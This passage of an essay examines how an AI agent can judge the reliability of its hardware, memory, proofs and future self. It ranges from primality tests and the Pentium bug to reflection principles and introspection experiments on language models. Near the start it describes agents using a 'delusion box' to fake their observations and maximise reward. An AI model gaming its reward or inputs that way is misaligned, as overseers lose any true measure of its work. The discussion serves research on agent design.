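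Hibbard addresses a similar problem involving observations. Other researchers had argued that many agents would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with whatever it likes. Hibbard's solution is to have the agent learn a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then compute utility from the state of that model.

In one of his examples, an agent earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the next state of a true-or-false variable. The variable keeps each value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, averaging 0.875 points per step. An agent that uses the delusion box loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. If utility depended only on observations, the agent could use the box to make every observation match its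 guess and score 1. Because utility depends on the modelled variable instead, the agent keeps watching the variable.

Hibbard supports the approach with two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep observing also depends on uncertainty, because an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it.

Model-based utility depends on the state of the world instead of the agent's observations, but it does not ensure that the agent evaluates that state correctly. The warehouse agent could have a perfect model of its trucks and still choose the bad schedule, because the fault occurs when the computer calculates the schedule's utility. Hibbard also proves that an agent will not choose to change its own utility function, but the proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, an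 assumption that Rowhammer or a neutron can violate.

He notes that his framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, and suggests that the agent's model of its environment should include it. For the faulty evaluator, it would be enough to model the possibility that an error made a score too high. The agent could then see that checking the winning schedule on another computer would lead to better deliveries.

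## How certain a reasoner can be if its hardware may have erred

A second computer can catch a corrupted delivery score, but it can also make errors. An agent therefore can't reduce the chance of a mistake to zero by checking its work, though it can estimate how much doubt remains.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of doubt. They consider reports that assign a very low probability to a catastrophe. Such a figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", the probability a reader should use is:

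P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument in a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe will happen. The reader's total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the argument implies that the catastrophe is impossible, the total can still be positive, because the argument may be flawed.

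The formula also applies to a single calculation. Let A mean "the hardware computed correctly" and X mean "the answer is wrong". If the program is correct, P(X | A) is zero, so P(X) equals P(X | not A) P(not A). An agent whose only evidence is this calculation can't reasonably be more confident in the answer than one minus that product.

When an agent judges whether a reading is wrong, the only faults that matter are those that could have produced that reading. Suppose the warehouse agent reads a stored total of 42, all totals from 1 to 100 were equally likely beforehand, and a fault corrupts one stored total in a million. If faults replace the total with a random 32-bit number, they will almost never produce 42, and the chance that this reading is wrong is only about 2 × 10^−14. If faults instead flip one random bit out of 32, six other totals (10, 34, 40, 43, 46 and 58) could have become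 42, and the chance is about 2 × 10^−7.

Hardware errors usually account for only a small part of the doubt about an argument. Ord and colleagues suggest, based partly on dosing errors in hospitals, that people get about one simple calculation in a thousand wrong. They also examine an argument of about 30 steps that put the risk of a particle collider destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at a later collider. No single calculation on a real computer could justify that much confidence, even if it were set up without human error.

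### A primality test on fallible hardware

Hardware matters more when the mathematics leaves almost no doubt, as in the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. To test an odd number N, the computer writes N − 1 as d × 2^s, where d is odd. It picks a random number a between 1 and N − 1, finds the remainder of a^d after division by N, and squares the result up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. N passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is N − 1. The test is useful because, as *Randomized Computation* states, a prime passes for every a, and an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices.

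For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 90 is 45 × 2. Dividing 10^45 by 91 leaves a remainder of 90, so 91 passes when a is 10. Dividing 2^45 by 91 leaves a remainder of 57, so setting a to 2 shows that 91 is composite. 91 passes for only 18 of the 90 possible values of a.

If the computer runs k rounds with independent choices of a, a composite number passes them all with probability at most 4^−k. For 40 rounds this is about 10^−24. *Prime Numbers* points out that extra rounds can easily make this probability smaller than the chance of a hardware fault.

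Suppose the hardware has a 10^−12 chance of reporting "prime" for a composite number. Few faults would do this, because an arithmetic fault usually gives a remainder other than 1 or N − 1, which makes the number look composite. If a fault did let a composite number pass one round, the other rounds would still expose it. The dangerous faults affect the final verdict, the count of completed rounds, or the stored copy of N. Even so, at 40 rounds a hardware fault is about a trillion times more likely than bad luck to cause a false "prime".

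| Test | Approximate limit on the chance that a composite passes |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds on one machine | 10^−6 |
| 20 rounds on one machine | 1.9 × 10^−12 |
| 40 rounds on one machine | 10^−12 |
| 40 rounds on each of two independent machines | 10^−24 |
| The same two machines with a shared flaw of 10^−9 | 10^−9 |

After about 20 rounds, further rounds on the same machine add very little certainty. A second machine helps much more, because both would have to make the same rare mistake. But a common-mode failure, such as a shared design flaw with a 10^−9 chance of passing this composite, sets a new limit on certainty.

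These figures are the probability that a composite number passes the test, which differs from the probability that a number that has passed is composite. *Prime Numbers* confuses the two when it describes a number that has passed as "probably prime with probability ≥ 1-4^-k". To find the probability that such a number is prime, one also needs to know how likely it was to be prime before the test.

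Among random odd numbers of 1,024 bits, composites outnumber primes by about 354 to 1. If every composite had the maximum one-in-four chance of passing a round, the odds that a number was composite would still be about 88 to 1 after one pass. Most composites pass far less often, so a single pass is much stronger evidence of primality than this. After 40 passes, the odds are at most about 3 × 10^−22 to 1 on perfect hardware, but about 3.5 × 10^−10 to 1 on the machine with a 10^−12 error. Someone who made N by multiplying two large primes should believe it is composite however many rounds it passes.

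### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor had a shared design flaw of this kind in 1994. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, explains that the chip used a form of long division and looked up each digit of the answer in a table. Five entries that should have been 2 were 0. When a division reached one of them, the chip subtracted nothing instead of twice the divisor. Intel blamed a script that copied the table incorrectly, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the bug to a mathematical mistake that left out 16 entries, 11 of which had no effect.

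MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* gives the example of 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but the Pentium returned 1.33374. Because the error depended only on the two numbers, every affected chip would make it. Ord and colleagues estimate that three to five million processors were affected.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, discovered the bug because he used different kinds of computers. He was summing the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) on half a dozen machines, and added a Pentium in March 1994. In June he noticed inconsistent results. He blamed his programs, then the compiler and operating system, then the motherboard, and only in late October became convinced that the chip was at fault. Intel had found the error through testing in May.

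A different calculation on the same chip could also have revealed the error. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3,145,727 and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 should give 0, but it gave 256. An agent that can't use another type of processor can therefore get a partly independent check of its answer by using a different method.

The bug's average frequency was a poor guide to how often a particular user would encounter it. According to Microprocessor Report (1994), Intel calculated that about one in nine billion pairs of numbers gave a wrong result, and most observers agreed. Intel estimated that an average user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. But Pratt got a division error every few minutes by starting with the number 1 and combining the results of random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. When he reduced small whole numbers by a millionth and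 then divided them, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. An agent should therefore estimate P(not A) for the kind of data it uses.

Pratt adds that test designers who believe the missing entries can never be reached have no reason to test them, so their tests are unlikely to find such a flaw. He also warns that checking a proof by hand can create false confidence.

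### Proofs that depend on a computer

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check more cases than a person could reasonably verify. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was a new kind of proof, because no mathematician could survey all of it and belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on what amounted to an experiment with a physical machine. Secco and Pereira, in *Proofs versus experiments*, connect this argument to Wittgenstein's view that a proof differs from an experiment in being surveyable.

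Critics replied that much of traditional mathematics rests on the same kind of evidence. A long calculation by hand depends on a brain and paper, and people make mistakes far more often than processors do. This reply is convincing about reliability, but it doesn't address the complaint that a computer's check of thousands of cases may not help anyone understand why a theorem is true.

The philosopher Don Fallis defended probabilistic tests, such as the Miller–Rabin primality test, as a way to establish mathematical truths. In September 1998 he discussed this with the mathematician Joe Shipman on FOM, a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Shipman wrote in *Probabilistic proofs* (1998) that after 500 rounds with random numbers from a physical source, the only realistic doubt was a mistake in running the test. A composite number would pass all 500 rounds with probability at most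 2^−1000. He said he would bet his life against $1,000 that a number was prime if it had passed on his own computer and on those of two referees. He would not make the same bet on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes that then had strong numerical support but no proof.

In *Probabilistic proofs* (1998), Fallis agreed that Rabin's test should count as proof. He had also asked why the evidence for a method's reliability couldn't itself be probabilistic, "all the way down". Shipman found this hard to imagine without a core of ordinary logic. Rabin's test has such a core, since mathematicians have proved the limit of 4^−k conventionally. Fallis answered in *Consensus vs Indubitability* (1998) that mathematicians might instead have compelling evidence from experience, as scientists do for their procedures.

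Others raised practical objections. Stephen Cook, a computer scientist, worried that someone could use a published table of random numbers to construct a false theorem that passed when checked with those numbers. Shipman replied that referees would expose the trick by drawing their own numbers. The logician Harvey Friedman, in another message (1998), asked for examples of interesting results that had first appeared with a probabilistic proof. He did not count the primality of a particular large number as an example.

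The hardware figures support Shipman and Fallis on certainty. If a machine has a 10^−12 chance of giving a wrong answer, it makes little sense to reject a test because it has a 10^−24 chance of failing by bad luck while trusting a conventional calculation on the same machine.

### Rechecking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It is a formal proof, meaning that every logical inference has been checked back to the axioms (Hales, *Formal Proof*). It has 17 million lines written for the proof checker Lean, so people depend on computers to check it far more than they did for the four-colour theorem.

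*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day and obtained the same file containing the full proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the file's fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one bit of the 61.6-gigabyte file changed. Random faults on dozens of separate computers would be very unlikely to produce identical wrong files.

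A fault while checking the file could let a false theorem pass only by hiding an invalid step in the proof. If the proof is valid, a fault can at worst cause a crash or a wrongful rejection. If one run has a 10^−9 chance of hiding an invalid step, the chance that three runs on independent hardware all hide it is 10^−27. The FOM message *Formally verifying "checkers is a draw"* also says that repeating the check will make the chance of random physical errors certifying a fake proof "astronomically low".

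Sutherland's machine rechecked the proof in about 28 minutes with a checker called nanoda and in just over three minutes with another, con-leche. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda and Lean's own checker also accepted the proof on servers at the University of Waterloo.

Running several different checkers also guards against mistakes in the software. Breitner, who created the checker con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people using AI models had found a burst of bugs in Lean's checkers that year. Con-leche therefore comes with a proof that its checking method can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura warns that the compiler used to build con-leche could still contain a bug. Breitner therefore translated con-leche into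 the programming language Rust to produce a second checker, con-ron, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. De Moura also describes a version of Lean's official checker that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with only about 76,000 lines. Six checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted it on Rubinstein's servers.

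Rechecking a proof on other hardware cannot show that the formal statement means what people think it means. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates this question from whether a formal proof follows the rules. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A subtler mistake could make a statement easier to prove than the intended theorem, and every computer would correctly accept a proof of it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had carefully vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that the proof matched it.

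Alpöge's result also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the primes. In 1976, Gary Miller published a version of the primality test that involves no chance, but its correctness depended on this hypothesis. Using a limit that Eric Bach published in 1990, the computer tries every a up to 2(ln N)². For a 1,024-bit number, this takes about a million rounds instead of 40. If the risk of a false verdict from hardware grows in proportion to running time, it rises from 10^−12 to about 2.5 × 10^−8. On real hardware, the version that involves no chance could therefore be less certain than the random one.

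### Hume's regress

If every check can fail, an agent might also doubt its estimate of how reliable a check is, and then doubt that doubt. In section 1.4.1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume observed that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people make mistakes when they apply them, so all knowledge becomes probability. People must then judge how reliable their judgement is, and that second judgement is also uncertain. Hume argued that each new doubt lowers the original confidence further, and that after endless repetitions none would remain.

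Suppose the doubt at level i multiplies the agent's confidence by 1 − εᵢ. If every ε is 1%, confidence falls below 50% after 69 levels and eventually approaches zero. But it need not approach zero if the doubts shrink quickly enough. For two levels, (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) equals 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + ε₁ε₂, which is at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂. Repeating this step gives:

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)… ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + …)

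An agent's doubts about its own estimates should shrink from one level to the next. Suppose an agent estimates a 1% chance that its answer is wrong, but also a 1% chance that the correct figure is 2%. Its overall chance of error rises only from 1% to 1.01%. If each further level adds a hundredth as much as the one before, the doubts add up to about 1.0101%, and confidence never falls below 98.98%.

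Confidence can approach zero even if the doubt shrinks at each level. If the doubts are 1%, then half of 1%, then a third of 1%, and so on, their sum grows without limit, although confidence takes about 10^30 levels to fall below 50%. The agent also needs a reason to think that its estimate isn't wildly wrong. A 1% chance that its answers were worthless would add almost a full percentage point to its doubt.

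Hume's calculation also counts the answer as wrong whenever a judgement fails. The formula from Ord and colleagues has a second term because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in an answer, sees a 1% chance that its assessment is unsound, and thinks the answer would then be right half the time. Its confidence falls to 98.51%. Even if it repeated this adjustment forever, its confidence would approach 50% instead of zero.

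A reasoner can regain some confidence by doubting its reasons for doubt. Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might be mistaken, and suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should accept a report's figure of one in a billion and a 10% chance that they should accept the revised figure of one in a million. The combined estimate is about one in ten million, which is closer to the report's figure than the revised one was.

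An agent can also avoid most of the regress by assigning a single probability to A, the claim that no relevant fault occurred in the calculation or in any of its checks. This prevents it from counting one power failure separately at every level. A real agent can run only a limited number of checks in any case. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed. The estimate for A may therefore also be wrong, which is a reason to leave some room for error but not to give up all confidence.

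Hume thought that people keep some beliefs because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. He also noticed that merchants don't rely only on an accountant's skill, but arrange their accounts so that errors show up. Running two different proof checkers serves the same purpose.

### Probabilities of 0 and 1

If some doubt always remains, it seems an agent should never assign anything a probability of exactly 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, defends this view in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008). He measures belief by the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a one-in-10^12 chance of error corresponds to about 40 bits of evidence, and a one-in-10^24 chance to about 80 bits. A probability of 1 would require infinitely many bits, which no finite set of checks can provide.

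The standard rules of probability require a reasoner to be certain of logical truths. The probabilities of possibilities that exclude each other and cover every case must add up to 1. A statement that is true in every case must therefore have probability 1, and on the usual treatment this includes 19 + 23 = 42. Yudkowsky acknowledges that without this requirement, theorists would have to rederive theorems that depend on probabilities adding up to 1.

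An agent that breaks this rule can accept a bet that is certain to lose money. If it gives 19 + 23 = 42 a probability of 0.999, it should be willing to sell for $0.999 a ticket that pays $1 if the equation is true, and it will always lose a tenth of a cent. But the loss shrinks with the doubt. If the doubt were 10^−12, the agent would lose only a millionth of a dollar on a ticket that pays $1 million.

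Being certain of a wrong answer can do much more harm. The rule requires the agent to be certain of every logical truth but doesn't identify those truths, so the agent has to work them out on its own hardware. If a fault makes 19 + 23 come out as 58 and the agent gives that result probability 1, updating by Bayes' rule can never correct the error.

The philosopher David Christensen considers the requirement to be fully confident in logical truths an ideal of rationality, but he argued in 2007 that it conflicts with another ideal, taking account of evidence about one's own reliability. A reasoner that has proved a theorem correctly may still have good reason to suspect a mistake in the proof. If it responds to that evidence, it must be less than fully confident in a logical truth. Ian Hacking had proposed a weaker requirement in 1967, which lets a person be uncertain about a logical truth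 until they know it. This suits an agent that hasn't finished a calculation. It helps less once the calculation is done, because the agent must still decide whether a result from fallible hardware counts as knowledge.

An agent can use both approaches if it distinguishes two statements. Inside its mathematical model, 19 + 23 = 42 has probability 1, and the agent can simplify equations without allowing for error at each step. The statement "my computer added these numbers correctly" concerns a physical event and has a probability below 1. When the agent orders a truck, it depends on both statements, so it should use the lower probability. This doesn't fully answer Christensen's objection, because the agent can learn the mathematical truth only through the physical event. The rule is still workable, and for one small sum the two probabilities will almost always lead to the same order.

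## Trusting one's own memory and future computations

To plan a year of deliveries, the warehouse agent must rely on totals it stored months ago and on schedules it has yet to compute. This requires two kinds of trust. Algorithm trust is confidence that the program would give the right answer on a perfect machine. Execution trust is confidence that the real machine did, or will do, what the program specifies.

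An algorithm and its execution can fail independently. If an agent adds 200 crates and 100 crates in an 8-bit register, which cannot hold a number above 255, perfect hardware stores 44 and the agent orders a truck that is far too small. Running the program on ten more computers would not help, because the algorithm is wrong and they would all return 44. If a neutron changes a stored 42 to 58, the error is in the execution, and a proof that the addition program is correct would not have prevented it.

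### Memories that the environment can rewrite

AIXI remembers every action and observation perfectly. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), drop that assumption but leave the agent with intact code and unlimited computing power. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns the agent's entire memory for the next step instead of a single new observation. A history is true if each step adds one action and one observation to the memory and changes nothing else, and counterfeit otherwise.

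The agent can detect some false records by recomputing its past decisions. If its record shows a count of 58 crates followed by an order for a 42-crate truck, but its program always orders a truck that matches the count, something has altered the record.

An environment that avoids such contradictions can rewrite the record indefinitely. In one proof, the environment lets the record grow by N steps, deletes the second half of them, changes the last remaining observation and starts again. The agent would have taken every action still in the record, so it can't detect the alterations by recomputing its actions, even though their number grows in proportion to time.

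A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. But Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that some environments could still replace a reward-seeking agent's memories without limit. Such an agent can eventually stop exploring and become predictable, so a false history can contain exactly the actions it would have chosen. A knowledge-seeking agent, which acts to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, should be vulnerable only a finite number of times, because no environment can keep predicting its actions.

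Unpredictable actions can also earn more reward. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the environment records which one it presses at the second step. Whenever the agent presses that button, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state and gives no reward. Pressing the other button earns a reward. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it never earns a reward, while an agent that tosses a coin earns one about half the time. A pseudorandom number generator would not help, because its internal state is part of the memory that the environment resets.

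However, an agent that acts at random can't recompute its past actions exactly, and Orseau and Ring leave open how it could check its history. They also note that recomputation fails if the environment can alter the agent's code, because the agent may have run a different program earlier.

These results describe the worst case, so they matter more for an agent whose notes other people or programs can edit than for one that faces only random faults. Random faults alter records without regard to the agent's program, and ordinary check bits catch most of them.

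### Deferring to a future self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that people should treat their future selves as experts. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes this "reflection principle" as:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

If a person learned that they would later believe A to degree r, they should believe it to degree r now. So their present confidence should equal the average of the confidence levels they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that tomorrow the warehouse agent will be 90% sure that a shipment is late, and a 70% chance that it will be 20% sure. Today it should be 41% sure.

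The original argument used bets. An agent that is 50% sure of A today, but certain to be 80% sure tomorrow, would sell a $1 ticket on A for 50 cents and buy it back for 80 cents, losing 30 cents whether or not A is true. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) replaced the bets with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster announces in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although every possible set of overnight data would bring the morning forecast below 20%, something is wrong with the forecaster's method. Van Fraassen concluded that a present opinion must at least lie within the range of opinions one might later hold.

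The principle is a bad guide for someone who expects to malfunction. Briggs recounts David Christensen's 1991 example, in which a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain they will take LSQ tomorrow should not believe today that they will be able to fly. In an example by William Talbott, someone eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and later to think there is only a 10% chance that they ate it, based on how often they eat spaghetti. They should still trust their senses now.

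Briggs therefore keeps the original principle only for people who are certain that they will respond correctly to true evidence. Everyone else should subtract their expected error:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D_r

D_r is the amount by which they expect r to exceed the confidence that true evidence would justify.

For a machine, a known hardware defect is the counterpart of the drug LSQ. An agent that will run on a flawed Pentium tomorrow can predict which divisions it will get wrong, and it should not adopt those answers today. A log that keeps monthly averages and deletes the daily counts loses details, as in the case of the forgotten meal.

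An agent usually knows only that a hardware fault is possible, so the size of D_r matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault tonight will leave the agent 99% sure of A whatever the evidence. If the hardware works, the agent will end up either 99% sure of A or almost certain that A is false. If A is 50% likely beforehand, learning that it will be 99% sure tomorrow should make the agent 98% sure today. If A is only 0.1% likely beforehand, the same news should make it 9% sure, because a fault is then ten times as likely as real evidence to have produced the confidence. If the chance of such a fault is one in a billion, the agent should defer almost completely to its future confidence in both cases. An agent on ordinary hardware can therefore usually follow the reflection principle, except when the conclusion is very surprising or it has reason to suspect its machine.

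Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, describes a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough to cause oxygen loss. Oxygen loss impairs judgement without the pilot feeling it, so the pilot should become much less confident in the calculation, even if it was flawless. An agent should respond in the same way if it learns that other servers from the same batch as its own have failed tests, even if its calculations look normal.

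### Proofs about a successor

An agent that rewrites its own program has to decide whether to trust the new version before running it. The agent can't predict each decision a more capable version will make, so it must rely on general facts about how that version reasons. Theorists call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in T that whatever the successor proves in T is true. Löb's theorem makes this impossible if T is consistent. The theorem is that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. If T could prove that implication for every statement φ, including 0 = 1, it would prove that 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

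Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff concluded, as *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains, that an agent can prove the reliability only of a reasoner with a strictly weaker system than its own. An agent that insisted on such proofs would have to give each successor a weaker logic. The paper proposes that the agent instead believe its own system is sound without proving this within the system. The agent already needs this belief to act on its own proofs, so it can extend the belief to a successor's proofs. More modest guarantees avoid the problem. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests requiring a proof with every self-modification, so that engineers can establish particular properties of a system that rewrites itself.

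Logical inductors use probabilities instead. A logical inductor is an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that its present expectations come to match what it expects its future expectations to be, a mathematical counterpart of van Fraassen's principle. It also has a self-trust property, roughly:

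P_n(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p

P_n(φ) is the inductor's probability for φ on day n, f(n) is a later day, and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". If the inductor supposes that it will later give φ more than 70%, it should give φ about 70% or more now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that the property holds only if the inductor has slightly imprecise access to its later probability. To see why, let φ be the statement "on day f(n), my probability for this statement will be at most p". If the inductor had exact access and knew that this probability would exceed p, it would know that φ was false and should give it a probability of 0.

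Both results are about algorithm trust. One can prove that a successor's code never acts without a valid safety proof. If a fault changes the stored verdict on a proof from "invalid" to "valid", the machine may take an unsafe action, but the theorem remains true because the code, run correctly, would not have taken it.

Likewise, P_f(n)(φ) is the number that the algorithm defines for that day, which may differ from the number in the computer's memory. In common number formats, flipping one exponent bit turns 0.25 into 1. The self-trust property would give the agent a reason to rely on 0.25, but the agent would read 1. To trust what it reads, the agent also needs evidence that the memory holds the number the algorithm defines. That evidence comes from tests and failure rates, which limit the agent's confidence here as they do for any other calculation.

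### Checks that run on the machine they test

An agent can test its processor, but the test runs on the same processor. Elga avoids the equivalent problem by assuming that oxygen loss does not affect the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to the danger. Engineers can't assume this about a faulty chip. The chance that an error escapes a check is:

P(error escapes) = P(answer is wrong) × P(check passes | answer is wrong)

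Repeating a sum on the same machine can expose an error caused by a neutron strike, since a strike is unlikely to cause the same error twice. If the machine's adder is defective, it may return the same wrong answer both times, so repeating the sum does little to confirm the result. Running the sum on a machine with a different processor design is a better check, because that machine is unlikely to share the defect.

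Checking a result with a different algorithm can reveal a hardware fault even on the same chip, as multiplying the quotient by the divisor did for the Pentium's division flaw. It can also expose a mistake in the original program. To catch a hardware fault, however, the second algorithm must use different circuits or give the same circuits different numbers. Checking a sum by subtraction, for example, may send the numbers through the same defective adder.

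Some answers are much easier to verify than to find. Suppose finding a way to pack crates into a truck takes 10^12 operations, while checking that a packing fits takes 1,000. If each operation has a 10^−15 chance of error, the search has about a 0.1% chance of at least one error, and the check has about a one in a trillion chance. The check is short enough to run on a simple separate chip, and it works no matter how the agent found the packing. It does not show that no smaller truck would do, and verifying that may be as hard as working it out.

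| Check | One-off fault | Defective processor | Wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program, same machine | Usually catches it | Often misses it | Misses it |
| Same program, different type of machine | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | Misses it |
| Different algorithm, same machine | Usually catches it | Sometimes catches it | Often catches it |
| Direct verification on another machine | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | Catches a wrong answer |

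Even an outside check can fail if the agent's faulty processor misreads its result. Engineers can reduce that risk by having a small separate device hold back the truck order until the two machines' results match. The device can fail too, but it makes only one comparison, so it is much easier to test than the agent.

### Whether a model can notice changes inside itself

A language model might also notice a fault through changes in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in late 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could detect deliberate changes to their activations. To represent "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the result to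 the model's activations during a different conversation, told the model that such injections were possible, and asked whether it noticed one.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without an injection, the standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but mentioned that the ocean remained calm.

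In another test, Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 something like a counterfeit memory by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply. When asked about the word, the model tended to call it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model seems to compare its recorded words with traces of what it meant to say, so changing both can mislead it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, models noticed tampering with written reasoning at only modest rates.

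Later work suggests that models detect more than they report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers suppressed the internal pattern that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

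A model can appear to detect an injection simply because the injection makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in a small Llama model, but the model could still identify which of ten sentences an injection had altered, with up to 88% accuracy. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that two large models often detected an injection but could not identify it. About three-quarters of the Qwen model's wrong guesses were "apple". For hardware faults, detecting that something was wrong would be useful even if the model could not identify the fault.

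But a flipped bit is probably harder to notice than an injected concept. Injecting a concept shifts many activations together, over many words, in a direction the model already uses to represent something, whereas a flipped bit changes one number and usually corresponds to no concept. Claude Opus 4.1 had more trouble detecting random injections, which also lack a meaning. It noticed only 9 out of 100 even when Lindsey made them much stronger than the concept injections that worked best.

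*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. The researchers either added random noise to a model's activations or set some of them to zero while it read one of two sentences. When the change was strong enough, all eight models tested could identify the altered sentence about 80% of the time or better, and most did so perfectly. But the changes affected every word of the sentence, in most tests at every layer, which is far more disruption than one flipped bit usually causes. A corrupted weight would also affect both sentences, so the model would have no normal one to compare against. And these experiments ran on working hardware, whereas a real fault could impair the model's ability to report it.

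False alarms are a further problem because faults are so rare. Suppose a fault affects one answer in a million, and a model detects 20% of faults but wrongly flags 1% of normal answers. Only about one alarm in 50,000 would be real. Lindsey's 100 trials without a false alarm are too few to rule out a 1% rate.

Measuring a model's activations from outside can work better than asking the model. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify which one from OLMo 3 32B's activations. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model itself 89.6%. When they made the change a few layers later, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Early in the model's training, the classifier was already right 98.3% of the time, while the model's accuracy was at chance. Such a classifier could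 run on a separate computer. It would still need an accurate copy of the activations, but it would not depend on the suspect processor to compute its result.

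## When a planner should look below the software

Checking one computer with another costs time and money, so an agent needs a rule for when its hardware deserves attention. Demski and Garrabrant, in their essay for MIRI, leave open when an agent should switch to a finer model, but decision theory offers a rule. *Learning to select computations* (2017) traces it to Russell and Wefald, who in 1991 defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. When no further computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. For a single look at the hardware, the rule comes to:

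value of looking = p × G − c

Here p is the probability that the finer model changes the decision, G is the average gain when it does, and c is the value of the resources it uses.

Suppose ordering the wrong truck costs the warehouse agent $300 and one stored total in a billion is wrong. Checking a total before ordering saves $0.0000003 on average, so even a check that costs a hundredth of a cent costs over 300 times what it saves. Checking the hardware becomes worthwhile once 16 crates have gone missing three times and the agent is considering a guard for $3,000. By then a defective memory cell is eight times as likely as theft, so storing the next total on a second machine costs a few cents and has about an 89% chance of saving the $3,000.

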